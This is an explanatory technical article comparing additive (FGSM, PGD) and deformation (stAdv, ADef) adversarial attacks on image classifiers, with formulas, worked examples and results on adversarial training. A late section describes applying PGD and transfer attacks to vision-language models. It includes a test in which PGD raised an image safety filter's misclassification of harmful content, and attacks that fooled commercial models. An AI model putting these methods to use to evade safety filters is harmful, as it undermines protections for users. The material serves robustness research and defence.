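# Additive and deformation attacks on image classifiers: FGSM, PGD, stAdv and ADef compared

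## Two ways to change an image so that a classifier errs

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, for instance "pelican" or "the digit 7". It is nearly always a neural network trained on a large collection of labelled pictures. An adversarial attack alters a picture so slightly that a person still sees the same thing in it, but the classifier returns a wrong label. Additive attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), add a small amount to each pixel value. Deformation attacks, such as stAdv and ADef, move pixels slightly, as if the picture lay on a rubber sheet, and leave their brightness and colour unchanged.

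Most experiments on these attacks use three public collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 × 28 grey pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

### What the attacker wants and knows

A picture x is stored as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label and predicts the label with the highest logit. The loss is a number that measures how badly the logits fit the correct label. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights until the loss is small, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to make the loss large. The attacker uses the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value, to find whether slightly raising or lowering that value would increase the loss, and how steeply.

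According to *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), an adversarial example must look similar to the original image but receive a different label from the classifier. Similarity has no precise definition here, since that would require a formal account of human vision. Researchers instead set a budget, which limits how large a perturbation the attacker may use. Much of the disagreement about attacks and defences is about what that budget should measure.

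*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced stAdv, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge of the model. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the specific wrong label that the attacker chose. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its weights and can therefore compute the input gradient. FGSM, PGD, stAdv and ADef all need that gradient, so in their basic form they are white-box attacks.

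The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of ( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

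θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss, and S for the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. The trained model's robustness can be measured by the attack success rate (lower is better for the defender), which is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal, and by robust accuracy (higher is better), which is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

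### Adding to pixel values

An additive attack outputs x + δ, where δ is an array of the same shape as the picture that holds one small change per pixel value. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, define the additive threat model as the set of all such sums for which some norm of δ stays below a bound ε. The usual choice is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value:

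‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| over all pixel values i

Other choices are the L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and the L0 norm, which counts how many values change. Under any of these norms, each δᵢ can be positive or negative independently of its neighbours. ε therefore has to be small, because a large bound would let an attacker add enough noise to make the picture unrecognisable. Typical L∞ bounds are 0.1 to 0.3 for MNIST, where digits stay legible under fairly heavy noise, and about 2/255 (0.008) for ImageNet.

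### Moving pixels

A deformation attack outputs x∘(id + τ), where the image x is a function that gives a colour at every point of a square. The flow field τ assigns a displacement vector to each pixel, and the colour at point u in the new image is the colour at u + τ(u) in the original. Each vector therefore points from a pixel in the output back to the point in the original that supplies its colour. The whole image shifts if all the vectors are the same, and bends if they vary smoothly. Where a vector ends between pixels, the attack blends the values of the nearest ones.

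Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, measure the size of a deformation by the T-norm, the largest distance by which the flow field moves any pixel:

‖τ‖T = max |τ(s, t)| over all pixels (s, t)

where |τ(s, t)| is the ordinary length of the arrow at column s and row t. A shift of two pixels sideways and one pixel up has a T-norm of √5, about 2.24. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the label with a T-norm of at most 3.

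There is less agreement on this budget than on the additive one. As Alaifari and colleagues remark, the T-norm is not a true distance between pictures, because two flow fields of different size can yield the same picture (moving pixels within a blank area changes nothing). Xiao and colleagues set no upper limit on displacement. Their attack instead uses a smoothness penalty, which grows with the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) objects that this leaves no direct measure of an attack's strength. Readers comparing the papers should also know that the stAdv paper writes f for the flow field and reserves τ for the weight on the smoothness penalty.

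Some researchers restrict the attacker to rotating and shifting the whole image (a rotation-translation attack) and limit the angle and the shift. Engstrom and colleagues allow up to 30 degrees and roughly a tenth of the image's width. These limits do not convert neatly into a limit on pixel displacement, or flow budget. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives the example of a five-degree rotation, which may be within a rotation budget but exceed a flow budget near the image's border. Rotating a 28 × 28 digit by five degrees moves its corner pixels by about 1.7 pixels, within a T-norm limit of 3. The same rotation moves the corner pixels of a 299 × 299 photograph by about 18 pixels, far over the limit, though the two rotations would look equally slight to a viewer.

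Attacks can also change an image in ways other than addition and deformation. Laidlaw and Feizi recolour pictures by applying the same function to every pixel's colour, so that all pixels of one shade of red, for example, become the same lighter red. In *NAPPure*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) write attacks in the general form f(x, ε), where ε now stands for whatever parameters the attacker controls. This form covers blurring a picture, deforming it and pasting a patch over part of it, and addition is the special case f(x, ε) = x + ε.

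### A row of six pixels

A one-row image of three black pixels followed by three white ones (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) illustrates the difference between the budgets. Suppose the attacker shifts the content one pixel to the left, and the last pixel, which has no right-hand neighbour to copy, keeps its value.

| Change | New row | Difference from the original | L∞ norm of the difference | T-norm of the flow |
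|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift left by one pixel | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift left by two pixels | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shift right by one pixel | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift left by half a pixel | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Add 0.1 everywhere | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.1 at every pixel | 0.1 | none |

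A one-pixel shift turns one black pixel fully white, so its L∞ norm is 1, the largest value possible when pixels range from 0 to 1. Adding 0.1 to every pixel gives an L∞ norm of 0.1, a tenth as large. An attacker would clip the resulting values of 1.1 to 1, which doesn't change the norm.

A viewer would probably say the reverse. The edge visibly moves in a row of six pixels, but a one-pixel shift is practically invisible in a photograph a few hundred pixels wide. Xiao and colleagues use this case to argue against pixel distances. Adding 0.1 everywhere turns black into dark grey, which a viewer would notice with the two pictures side by side. Without the original, the viewer might not notice, since people tolerate a good deal of uniform lightening, as Laidlaw and Feizi point out. If the attacker instead added 0.1 to some pixels and subtracted it from others in an irregular pattern, the L∞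 norm would still be 0.1, but smooth areas would look grainy.

Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online participants a photograph deformed by stAdv next to its original for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Participants picked the deformed one in 47.01% of trials, where 50% would mean that the two looked equally realistic. The deformations evidently did not look doctored, but the test did not measure whether people could spot a difference.

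### The two meanings of "linear"

Some writers call additive attacks linear and deformation attacks non-linear. These labels are correct if they refer to how the output image depends on what the attacker controls. In an additive attack, the attacker controls the perturbation δ, which is itself the change to the image. Doubling δ doubles the change, and applying two perturbations together adds their changes.

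In a deformation attack the attacker controls τ, and the rule fails, as the table shows. When the shift doubles from one pixel to two, the difference at the third pixel stays at 1, and the second pixel changes as well. A shift to the right does not reverse the differences produced by a shift to the left, because it alters a different pixel. The rule fails because τ appears inside the picture function, where it changes the position at which a colour is read, and colours do not vary in proportion to position.

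Deformation is linear in the image but non-linear in the flow field τ. For a fixed τ, every output pixel is a fixed weighted average of input pixels, so deforming the image amounts to multiplying it by a matrix that depends on τ. Halving every pixel value in the original therefore halves every value in the deformed image.

In this literature, "linear" can also describe the classifier rather than the attack. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and lecture notes from MIT add that the most common type of network is piecewise linear. Whether this explanation is correct doesn't affect how the attacks are labelled, because an attacker can deform a picture to fool a perfectly linear classifier or add noise to fool a highly non-linear one.

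### Why a larger additive budget is no answer

Any deformation can also be written as an addition, where the added term δ is the deformed image minus the original. But protection against additive attacks doesn't automatically cover deformations, because δ can be large. At each pixel, δ is roughly the displacement multiplied by how steeply the brightness changes there, so even a small movement across a sharp edge produces a large difference.

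Alaifari and colleagues measured this on the pictures that ADef produced. On two MNIST networks, the largest displacement averaged about 1.2 and 1.1 pixels, yet the L∞ norm of the difference averaged about 0.75 and 0.77, against a usual budget of at most 0.3. On two ImageNet networks, the largest displacement averaged under 0.6 of a pixel, and the L∞ norm averaged 0.20 and 0.19, around 25 times the usual budget of 2/255. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set. None of the results fell within the usual budget for the L∞ norm or for either of the two other norms they measured.

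Raising ε until it includes such pictures does not work. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, and no classifier can recover the label from that. Nan and colleagues make the general point that a budget large enough to allow these differences also allows plausible pictures of other classes. A deformation budget does not include every small additive change either, because no flow field can brighten a uniformly grey wall, whereas adding 0.1 to every pixel does.

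### From 2013 to 2018

Deliberate attacks on machine learning predate deep networks; in 2004 researchers were already rewording e-mails to get past linear spam filters. Work on attacking deep image classifiers began in December 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest array r that, when added to an image x, made the network assign a label of their choosing, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. In this way they made a well-known ImageNet classifier label a series of different pictures as ostriches. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this slow search with FGSM, which takes a single step along the signs of the input gradient. PGD followed in June 2017, when Mądry and colleagues repeated that step many times and built adversarial training around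 it. They considered only L∞ budgets and named richer notions of visual similarity as a direction for future work.

By then others had begun to study geometric attacks. Engstrom and colleagues credit Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard with first observing, in a 2015 paper, that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks. They published their own study of such attacks in December 2017. Xiao and colleagues released stAdv in January 2018, and ADef followed in April, based on work that first appeared in Gauksson's 2017 master's thesis. Researchers still devise new deformation attacks, such as *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which warps radar images to fool target-recognition systems.

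### Does a defence against one kind work against the other?

The min-max formula gives a guarantee only for perturbations inside the set S. If training drives the inner maximum close to zero, no permitted δ fools the network. When S is an L∞ ball, as it was for Mądry and colleagues, nearly all visible deformations lie outside it, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Adversarial training on additive attacks may or may not protect a network against deformations. Both kinds of attack use the gradient with respect to the input image, so training that makes the network less sensitive to its pixels in general could help against both. But training could also make the network insensitive only to the particular patterns that additive attacks produce. The same doubt applies to other defences. Purification processes an image to remove a possible perturbation before the classifier receives it, and a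 method designed to remove added noise may do nothing about a bent outline. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the prediction, but it guarantees nothing about perturbations outside that budget. Experiments and proofs are therefore needed to establish whether a defence against one kind of attack works against the other, and the answer may differ between defences.

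## How FGSM and PGD build additive perturbations

FGSM and PGD both search for the array δ, with L∞ norm at most ε, that raises the classifier's loss most. FGSM computes the input gradient once, while PGD recomputes it after each of many small steps.

### One step along the signs of the gradient

Write gᵢ for the input gradient at pixel value i, and suppose that the loss changes along a straight line when the picture changes a little. Then

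L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where n is the number of pixel values. Replacing the loss with this sum is known as linearising it. Under an L∞ budget the attacker may choose each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other changes are, so the sum splits into n separate problems. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The solution is therefore

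δ = ε · sign(g)

and the linearised loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). The attacker adds δ to the picture and clips any value that falls below 0 or above 1. All of this takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back.

FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full ε, even where the gradient is tiny, because an L∞ constraint limits each value separately and changing one less doesn't allow a larger change in another. An L2 constraint would make the perturbation δ proportional to the gradient g, with most of the change in the pixels where the gradient is largest. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and takes a step that reduces it. ADef also uses a linearisation, but with respect to the flow field.

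### How small changes add up

The simplest case is a classifier that computes a single score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with one fixed weight per pixel value. Here the linear formula is exact. The most damaging perturbation changes the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which equals εmn if m is the mean size of a weight. An MNIST digit has n = 784 pixels. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the score moves by

0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6

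If the classifier is a logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, a score of 6.9 corresponds to 99.9% confidence in the correct label. Lowering the score by 19.6 gives −12.7, or more than 99.999% confidence in the wrong label. For real digits, 19.6 is an upper limit, because nearly every MNIST pixel is close to 0 or 1 and clipping cancels changes that would push a pixel outside that range.

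Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If the attacker picks the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.25 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.7 (taking every weight to have size 0.1). The attack is 28 times as strong because all its changes move the score in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a perturbation's effect on the score can grow with the number of pixels even though its L∞ norm doesn't. The effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels only if the mean size of the weights stays the same as pictures get larger.

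"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests FGSM on a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassifies 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits attacked with ε = 0.25.

### PGD: many steps and a fence

Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient at the original picture may be a poor guide to the loss some distance away. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had already repeated the FGSM step in 2016. Mądry and colleagues added a random start and made the result their standard attack. With a step size α, usually well below ε, it runs as follows:

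1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel value a number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current picture, and move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget. Any pixel value that is now more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest permitted one.
4. Clip all values to the range from 0 to 1.
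5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from new random points if computing time allows, and keep the picture with the highest loss.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ) )

where xᵗ is the picture after t steps, ∇ₓL is the input gradient and Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel value was 0.50 in the original, ε is 0.10 and α is 0.04. If the value has reached 0.58 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 0.62 and the projection returns it to 0.60. (The attack climbs the loss. It bears the name "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

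A loss with a single variable shows why small steps help. Let L(δ) = δ − 2δ², with a budget of 1. The slope is 1 − 4δ, so the loss peaks at 0.125 when δ = 0.25, then falls. FGSM computes a slope of 1 at the starting point and moves the full distance to δ = 1. PGD, without its random start and with α = 0.2, reverses direction when the slope changes sign.

| Attack | δ | Loss | Slope at that point |
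|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| PGD, step 1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| PGD, step 2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | −0.6 |
| PGD, step 3 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

PGD then alternates between 0.2 and 0.4, close to the peak. FGSM does worse than no attack, lowering the loss from 0 for the original picture to −1. This also happens in real networks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 work on fast training, reports training pictures whose loss fell under a one-step attack meant to raise it, and calls such cases "abnormal adversarial examples".

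PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss either, since a network's loss can have many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to see how much this matters. The runs ended at many different peaks, as far apart as random points in the budget, but for any one image the loss at those peaks was nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will find much higher peaks. An isolated higher peak could still exist, since their experiment would probably have missed it.

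### PGD as the inner half of training

For logistic regression, the inner maximum of the min-max formula has an exact solution. If the correct label y is coded as 1 or −1 and b is a constant, the strongest attack lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the trainer can write that amount directly into the loss. No such formula exists for a deep network, so the trainer approximates the maximum with PGD. For each batch of training pictures, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then takes a gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures.

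Training on attacked pictures doesn't obviously lower the worst-case loss, because the worst δ changes whenever the weights do. By Danskin's theorem, the trainer can ignore this change, because the gradient at the exact maximum is the correct one for the outer problem. But the theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds here. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead, and observed that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

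Their training runs used 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST, with ε = 0.3, and 7 steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. A normally trained MNIST network was 99.2% accurate on clean digits and 6.4% accurate under FGSM. The PGD-trained networks did much better:

| Attack on the PGD-trained network | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
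| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps with 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

The figures date from 2017, but the pattern in each column holds generally. A stronger search finds more errors in the same network, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. On CIFAR-10, using FGSM alone would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points.

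Adversarial training lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean pictures by about eight points, from the 95.2% it reached with ordinary training. It also required a large network. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every picture, although they classified accurately after ordinary training. All these results concern additive attacks, not deformations.

### Is linearity the reason the attacks work?

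Goodfellow and colleagues based FGSM on their hypothesis that neural networks are too linear. Engineers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. If this makes the whole network nearly linear around each image, thousands of small pixel changes should add up in the network as they do in a single linear score.

Their main evidence was that the attack works. With ε = 0.25, a maxout network (built from linear pieces) misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples from MNIST, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they varied ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, the logits rose and fell in visibly straight stretches, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. When the maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The same comparison between the maxout network and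 a deliberately non-linear classifier gave 54.3%. The higher agreement with the linear classifier fits the idea that the maxout network had learned something close to a linear classifier.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured linearity directly for piecewise linear networks, which are exactly linear within small regions and bend at the borders between them. Their algorithm finds every border that a straight line through the space of pictures crosses. They drew a line from each picture to an FGSM version that fooled the network, and another to a version with random noise of the same size. The FGSM line crossed many borders, whereas the original and adversarial pictures would lie in the same region if the linearity hypothesis held strictly. It also usually crossed more borders than the random line did. For normally trained networks, the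 median ratio of the density of crossings on the FGSM line to that on the random line was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76.

A network's gradient can change often but only slightly, so the gradients along the step were also compared with the gradient at the original image. The average error exceeded 250%, so the network is clearly not linear over the distance that FGSM covers. The step still raises the loss as long as the gradients along the way agree with the first one in enough of their signs, even if their sizes vary a great deal.

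Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, found evidence that seems to conflict with Sotoudeh and Thakur's. They continued a PGD-like attack from both clean and already attacked pictures, and compared the directions of the gradients at the points it visited. The gradients agreed more closely when the picture had already been attacked, and the agreement increased with ε. This held for a small CIFAR-10 network and two large ImageNet ones. However, Sotoudeh and Thakur followed the straight line out from a clean picture, while Zhou and Patel examined the area where a long attack ends up. A network could well be nonlinear along that line and fairly linear in that area.

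How close a network is to linear depends on ε and on how the network was trained. Mądry and colleagues noticed that as ε grew, successful perturbations agreed less with the original gradient, and some pointed against it. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the same change in the picture crossed up to five times fewer borders between linear regions in networks trained to resist attacks, with PGD or DiffAI. FGSM approximates the worst case better on such networks, which suggests a way to train them with less computation.

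### Why training on FGSM alone can collapse

Training against ten-step PGD takes eleven gradient computations per picture, ten for the attack and one for the weights, while training against FGSM takes two. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM pictures, and its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that at large ε, FGSM training gave no protection against PGD. The network adapted to the narrow set of patterns that FGSM produces.

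Eric Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that the failure can be sudden, and named it catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) describe a mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. For about 23 passes through the training data, FGSM was a good stand-in for PGD, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Then, within a single pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7% in the same pass, so a test with FGSM alone would have wrongly suggested that the network had become much more robust.

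Over the same pass, the network stopped being locally linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this by the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05, where 1 means the two gradients point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

When trained on FGSM images, the network only needs to lower its loss at the point FGSM reaches. It can do this by becoming robust across the whole budget, or by bending its loss so that the gradient at the clean image leads to a harmless perturbation. In the one-variable example, L(δ) = δ − 2δ², FGSM steps past the peak of 0.125 to a point where the loss is −1, while PGD finds the peak.

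Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with only one layer of four filters, each of which scans the picture for a small pattern. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. When they set it to zero, the cosine recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to individual filters in deep networks.

Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point, as PGD does, and believed that the greater variety of training pictures prevented the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by forcing PGD to change every pixel by exactly ε, as FGSM does. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety made no difference. A random start does shorten the perturbation on average, which keeps it where the linear approximation is better. Reducing the FGSM step from 8/255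 to 7/255 worked about as well as the random start. With training stopped before any collapse, robust accuracy was 45.35% with the smaller step, 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full step.

Neither remedy helps much. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest ε at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty, GradAlign, that grows as the cosine falls. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training, losing much of the time that FGSM saves. The collapse also depends on the data. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at the usual budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

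Researchers are still studying what causes the collapse and how to prevent it. *SORA* (2026) groups the remedies into added randomness, training penalties and step sizes that adapt during training. N-FGSM, one of the random methods, uses stronger noise than Wong and colleagues did. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) credits N-FGSM with preventing the collapse but notes that many other fast methods can still suffer from it.

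There is less agreement on what causes the collapse. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the network loses features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a fixed response, with the FGSM perturbation as the trigger. The most recent account, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), attributes it to a gradual drift of the weights. These accounts may describe the same event at different levels, since a network that has learned to recognise FGSM's patterns could also have lost other features and become less linear.

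### The attacks in current use

FGSM now serves mainly as a building block and a quick check. Mądry and colleagues warned early on against relying on it for evaluation. They cited a 2015 paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a budget large enough for an attacker to turn every image uniformly grey.

PGD can also make a defence look more robust than it is if the tester picks a poor step size or too few steps. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to remove those choices. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that uses no gradients, which still works where a defence has made the gradients useless. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein retested most of the defences published shortly before. Andriushchenko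 and Flammarion report that defences said to beat PGD training without extra data turned out to be less robust than claimed.

AutoAttack has since become the usual test for additive robustness. On Zhou and Patel's normally trained CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 4/255, accuracy was 6.4% under PGD, 5.1% under a self-tuning version of PGD and 2.1% under AutoAttack. All four of AutoAttack's component attacks are additive, though, so a high score does not directly measure robustness to deformations.

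The same methods work on vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. The attacker replaces the classifier's loss with the model's loss on its answer and leaves the question unchanged. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD against two open models on 500 questions about photographs:

| Model | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 128/255 |
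|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8% | 36.2% | 33.0% | 36.2% | 37.4% |

The table gives reason to doubt Fox and colleagues' conclusion that Llama was the more robust model at large budgets because it lost fewer points. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 128/255, so worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget. Llama's measured accuracy did rise, so the attack evidently missed many perturbations that would have worked. Llama's accuracy without an attack was also far below the 75.2% that Meta, its developer, reports for the full set of questions, probably because of how the experiment prompted the model. The results show that PGD harms both models, but not how much harm a stronger attack would do. In a 2024 test by Meta that Fox and colleagues cite, PGD at 8/255 raised the rate at which an image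 safety filter misclassified harmful content from 21% to 70%.

Companies usually keep the weights of their commercial models secret, so an attacker cannot compute the gradients. The attacker can instead try a transfer attack, which means building the perturbation on a freely available network and hoping that it also fools the secret one. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) built their perturbations on ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier. They took ten FGSM-like steps of 2/255 within a budget of 16/255, with momentum, meaning that each step follows a running total of gradients rather than just the latest one. At each step they averaged the gradient over 20 altered copies of the picture, many of them tilted as if photographed from another angle, so that the perturbation would not depend on quirks of ResNet-50.

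They then asked three commercial models to name the main object in each of 100 attacked pictures. The best version of the attack produced wrong answers for 81% of the pictures with Qwen2-VL, 82% with Claude-3.5 and 75% with GPT-4o. They also used Claude-3.5 to grade the answers. Newer models have since replaced all three. The method warps pictures while it searches, but the attack it produces is additive.

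## How stAdv searches for a deformation

stAdv computes two numbers for every pixel, a horizontal and a vertical displacement, whereas FGSM and PGD compute one small change for every pixel value. That makes 1,568 numbers for an MNIST digit and 178,802 for a 299 × 299 photograph. Xiao and colleagues adjust all of them together so that the classifier returns the attacker's chosen label and neighbouring pixels have nearly the same displacement.

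### Reading a colour between pixels

stAdv works backwards, looking up each new pixel's colour at a place in the original, so every new pixel gets exactly one colour. If the attack pushed the original pixels forward instead, two of them could land in the same place and leave a gap elsewhere.

The place usually lies between pixels, so stAdv blends the four nearest ones by bilinear interpolation:

x′(i) = sum over the four neighbours q of x(q) · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|)

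where x′(i) is the new value of pixel i, (u, v) is the place its displacement points to, and x(q) and (u_q, v_q) are the value and position of neighbour q. The closer a neighbour is, the more it counts.

Take a pixel with brightness 0.2 whose displacement is 0.25 of a pixel to the right and 0.5 down:

| Neighbour | Brightness | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (the pixel itself) | 0.2 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.075 |
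| Top right | 0.8 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.100 |
| Bottom left | 0.4 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.150 |
| Bottom right | 1.0 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.125 |

The contributions add up to 0.45, so the pixel brightens from 0.2 to 0.45.

### How the gradient steers the flow

The attack also needs the derivatives of the sampled brightness, 0.45, with respect to the displacement. Brightness rises by 0.6 from left to right in both rows, so the horizontal derivative is 0.6. Sampling another 0.1 of a pixel to the right would give 0.51. Brightness rises by 0.2 from top to bottom in both columns, so the vertical derivative is 0.2.

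The input gradient measures how the attacker's loss changes with the pixel's brightness. Multiplying it by the rate at which brightness changes with displacement gives the effect of the displacement on the loss. If the input gradient at this pixel is −3, the loss changes at a rate of −3 × 0.6 = −1.8 per pixel of movement to the right and −3 × 0.2 = −0.6 per pixel downwards. Because stAdv, unlike PGD, minimises its loss, it should move the lookup point further right and down, but mostly right. In a colour picture, one displacement changes all three colour values, so the products for the three colours are added together.

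*AutoFFS* (Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues, 2026) also produces adversarial deformations, to help plan facial feminisation surgery. It reshapes three-dimensional scans of skulls until classifiers change the predicted sex.

Because the gradient is a product, it is zero wherever the image is uniform, however sensitive the classifier is to that spot. The formula also uses only the four pixels around the lookup point, so an edge three pixels away doesn't affect a displacement until the lookup point reaches it.

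### What the search minimises

The attacker's loss comes from an additive attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017. That attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label, whereas PGD looks for the most damaging one within a budget. For a target label t the loss is

L_adv = max( highest logit among the other labels − logit of t, κ )

Xiao and colleagues set κ to 0. If the logits are 7 for "pelican", 5 for "goose" and 2 for the target "goldfish", the loss is 7 − 2 = 5. Once "goldfish" has the highest logit, the loss stays at 0 and gives the attack no reason to push further. The loss used in training would keep rewarding extra confidence, and so extra distortion. (To demand a lead of κ logits before stopping, an attacker would write −κ in the formula.)

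The smoothness penalty compares every pixel p with its neighbours q:

L_flow = sum over p and q of √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

where Δu and Δv are the horizontal and vertical displacements. Each term is the length of the difference between two neighbouring displacements. If one pixel has the displacement (0.25, 0.5) and the next has (0.55, 0.9), they differ by (0.3, 0.4) and the term is 0.5. This is a form of total variation, which Leonid Rudin and colleagues used in 1992 to remove noise from pictures.

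If every pixel moves by the same amount, all the differences are zero and so is the penalty. stAdv can therefore shift the whole picture by ten pixels without any penalty. The penalty also enforces smoothness less strictly than its name suggests. Along a row of pixels, a displacement that climbs from 0 to 1 in ten steps of 0.1 adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the penalty, the same as a sudden jump from 0 to 1. One of the penalties that Friedrich and colleagues use squares the differences. The gradual climb then adds only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, while the jump still adds 1, so this penalty favors spreading a movement out.

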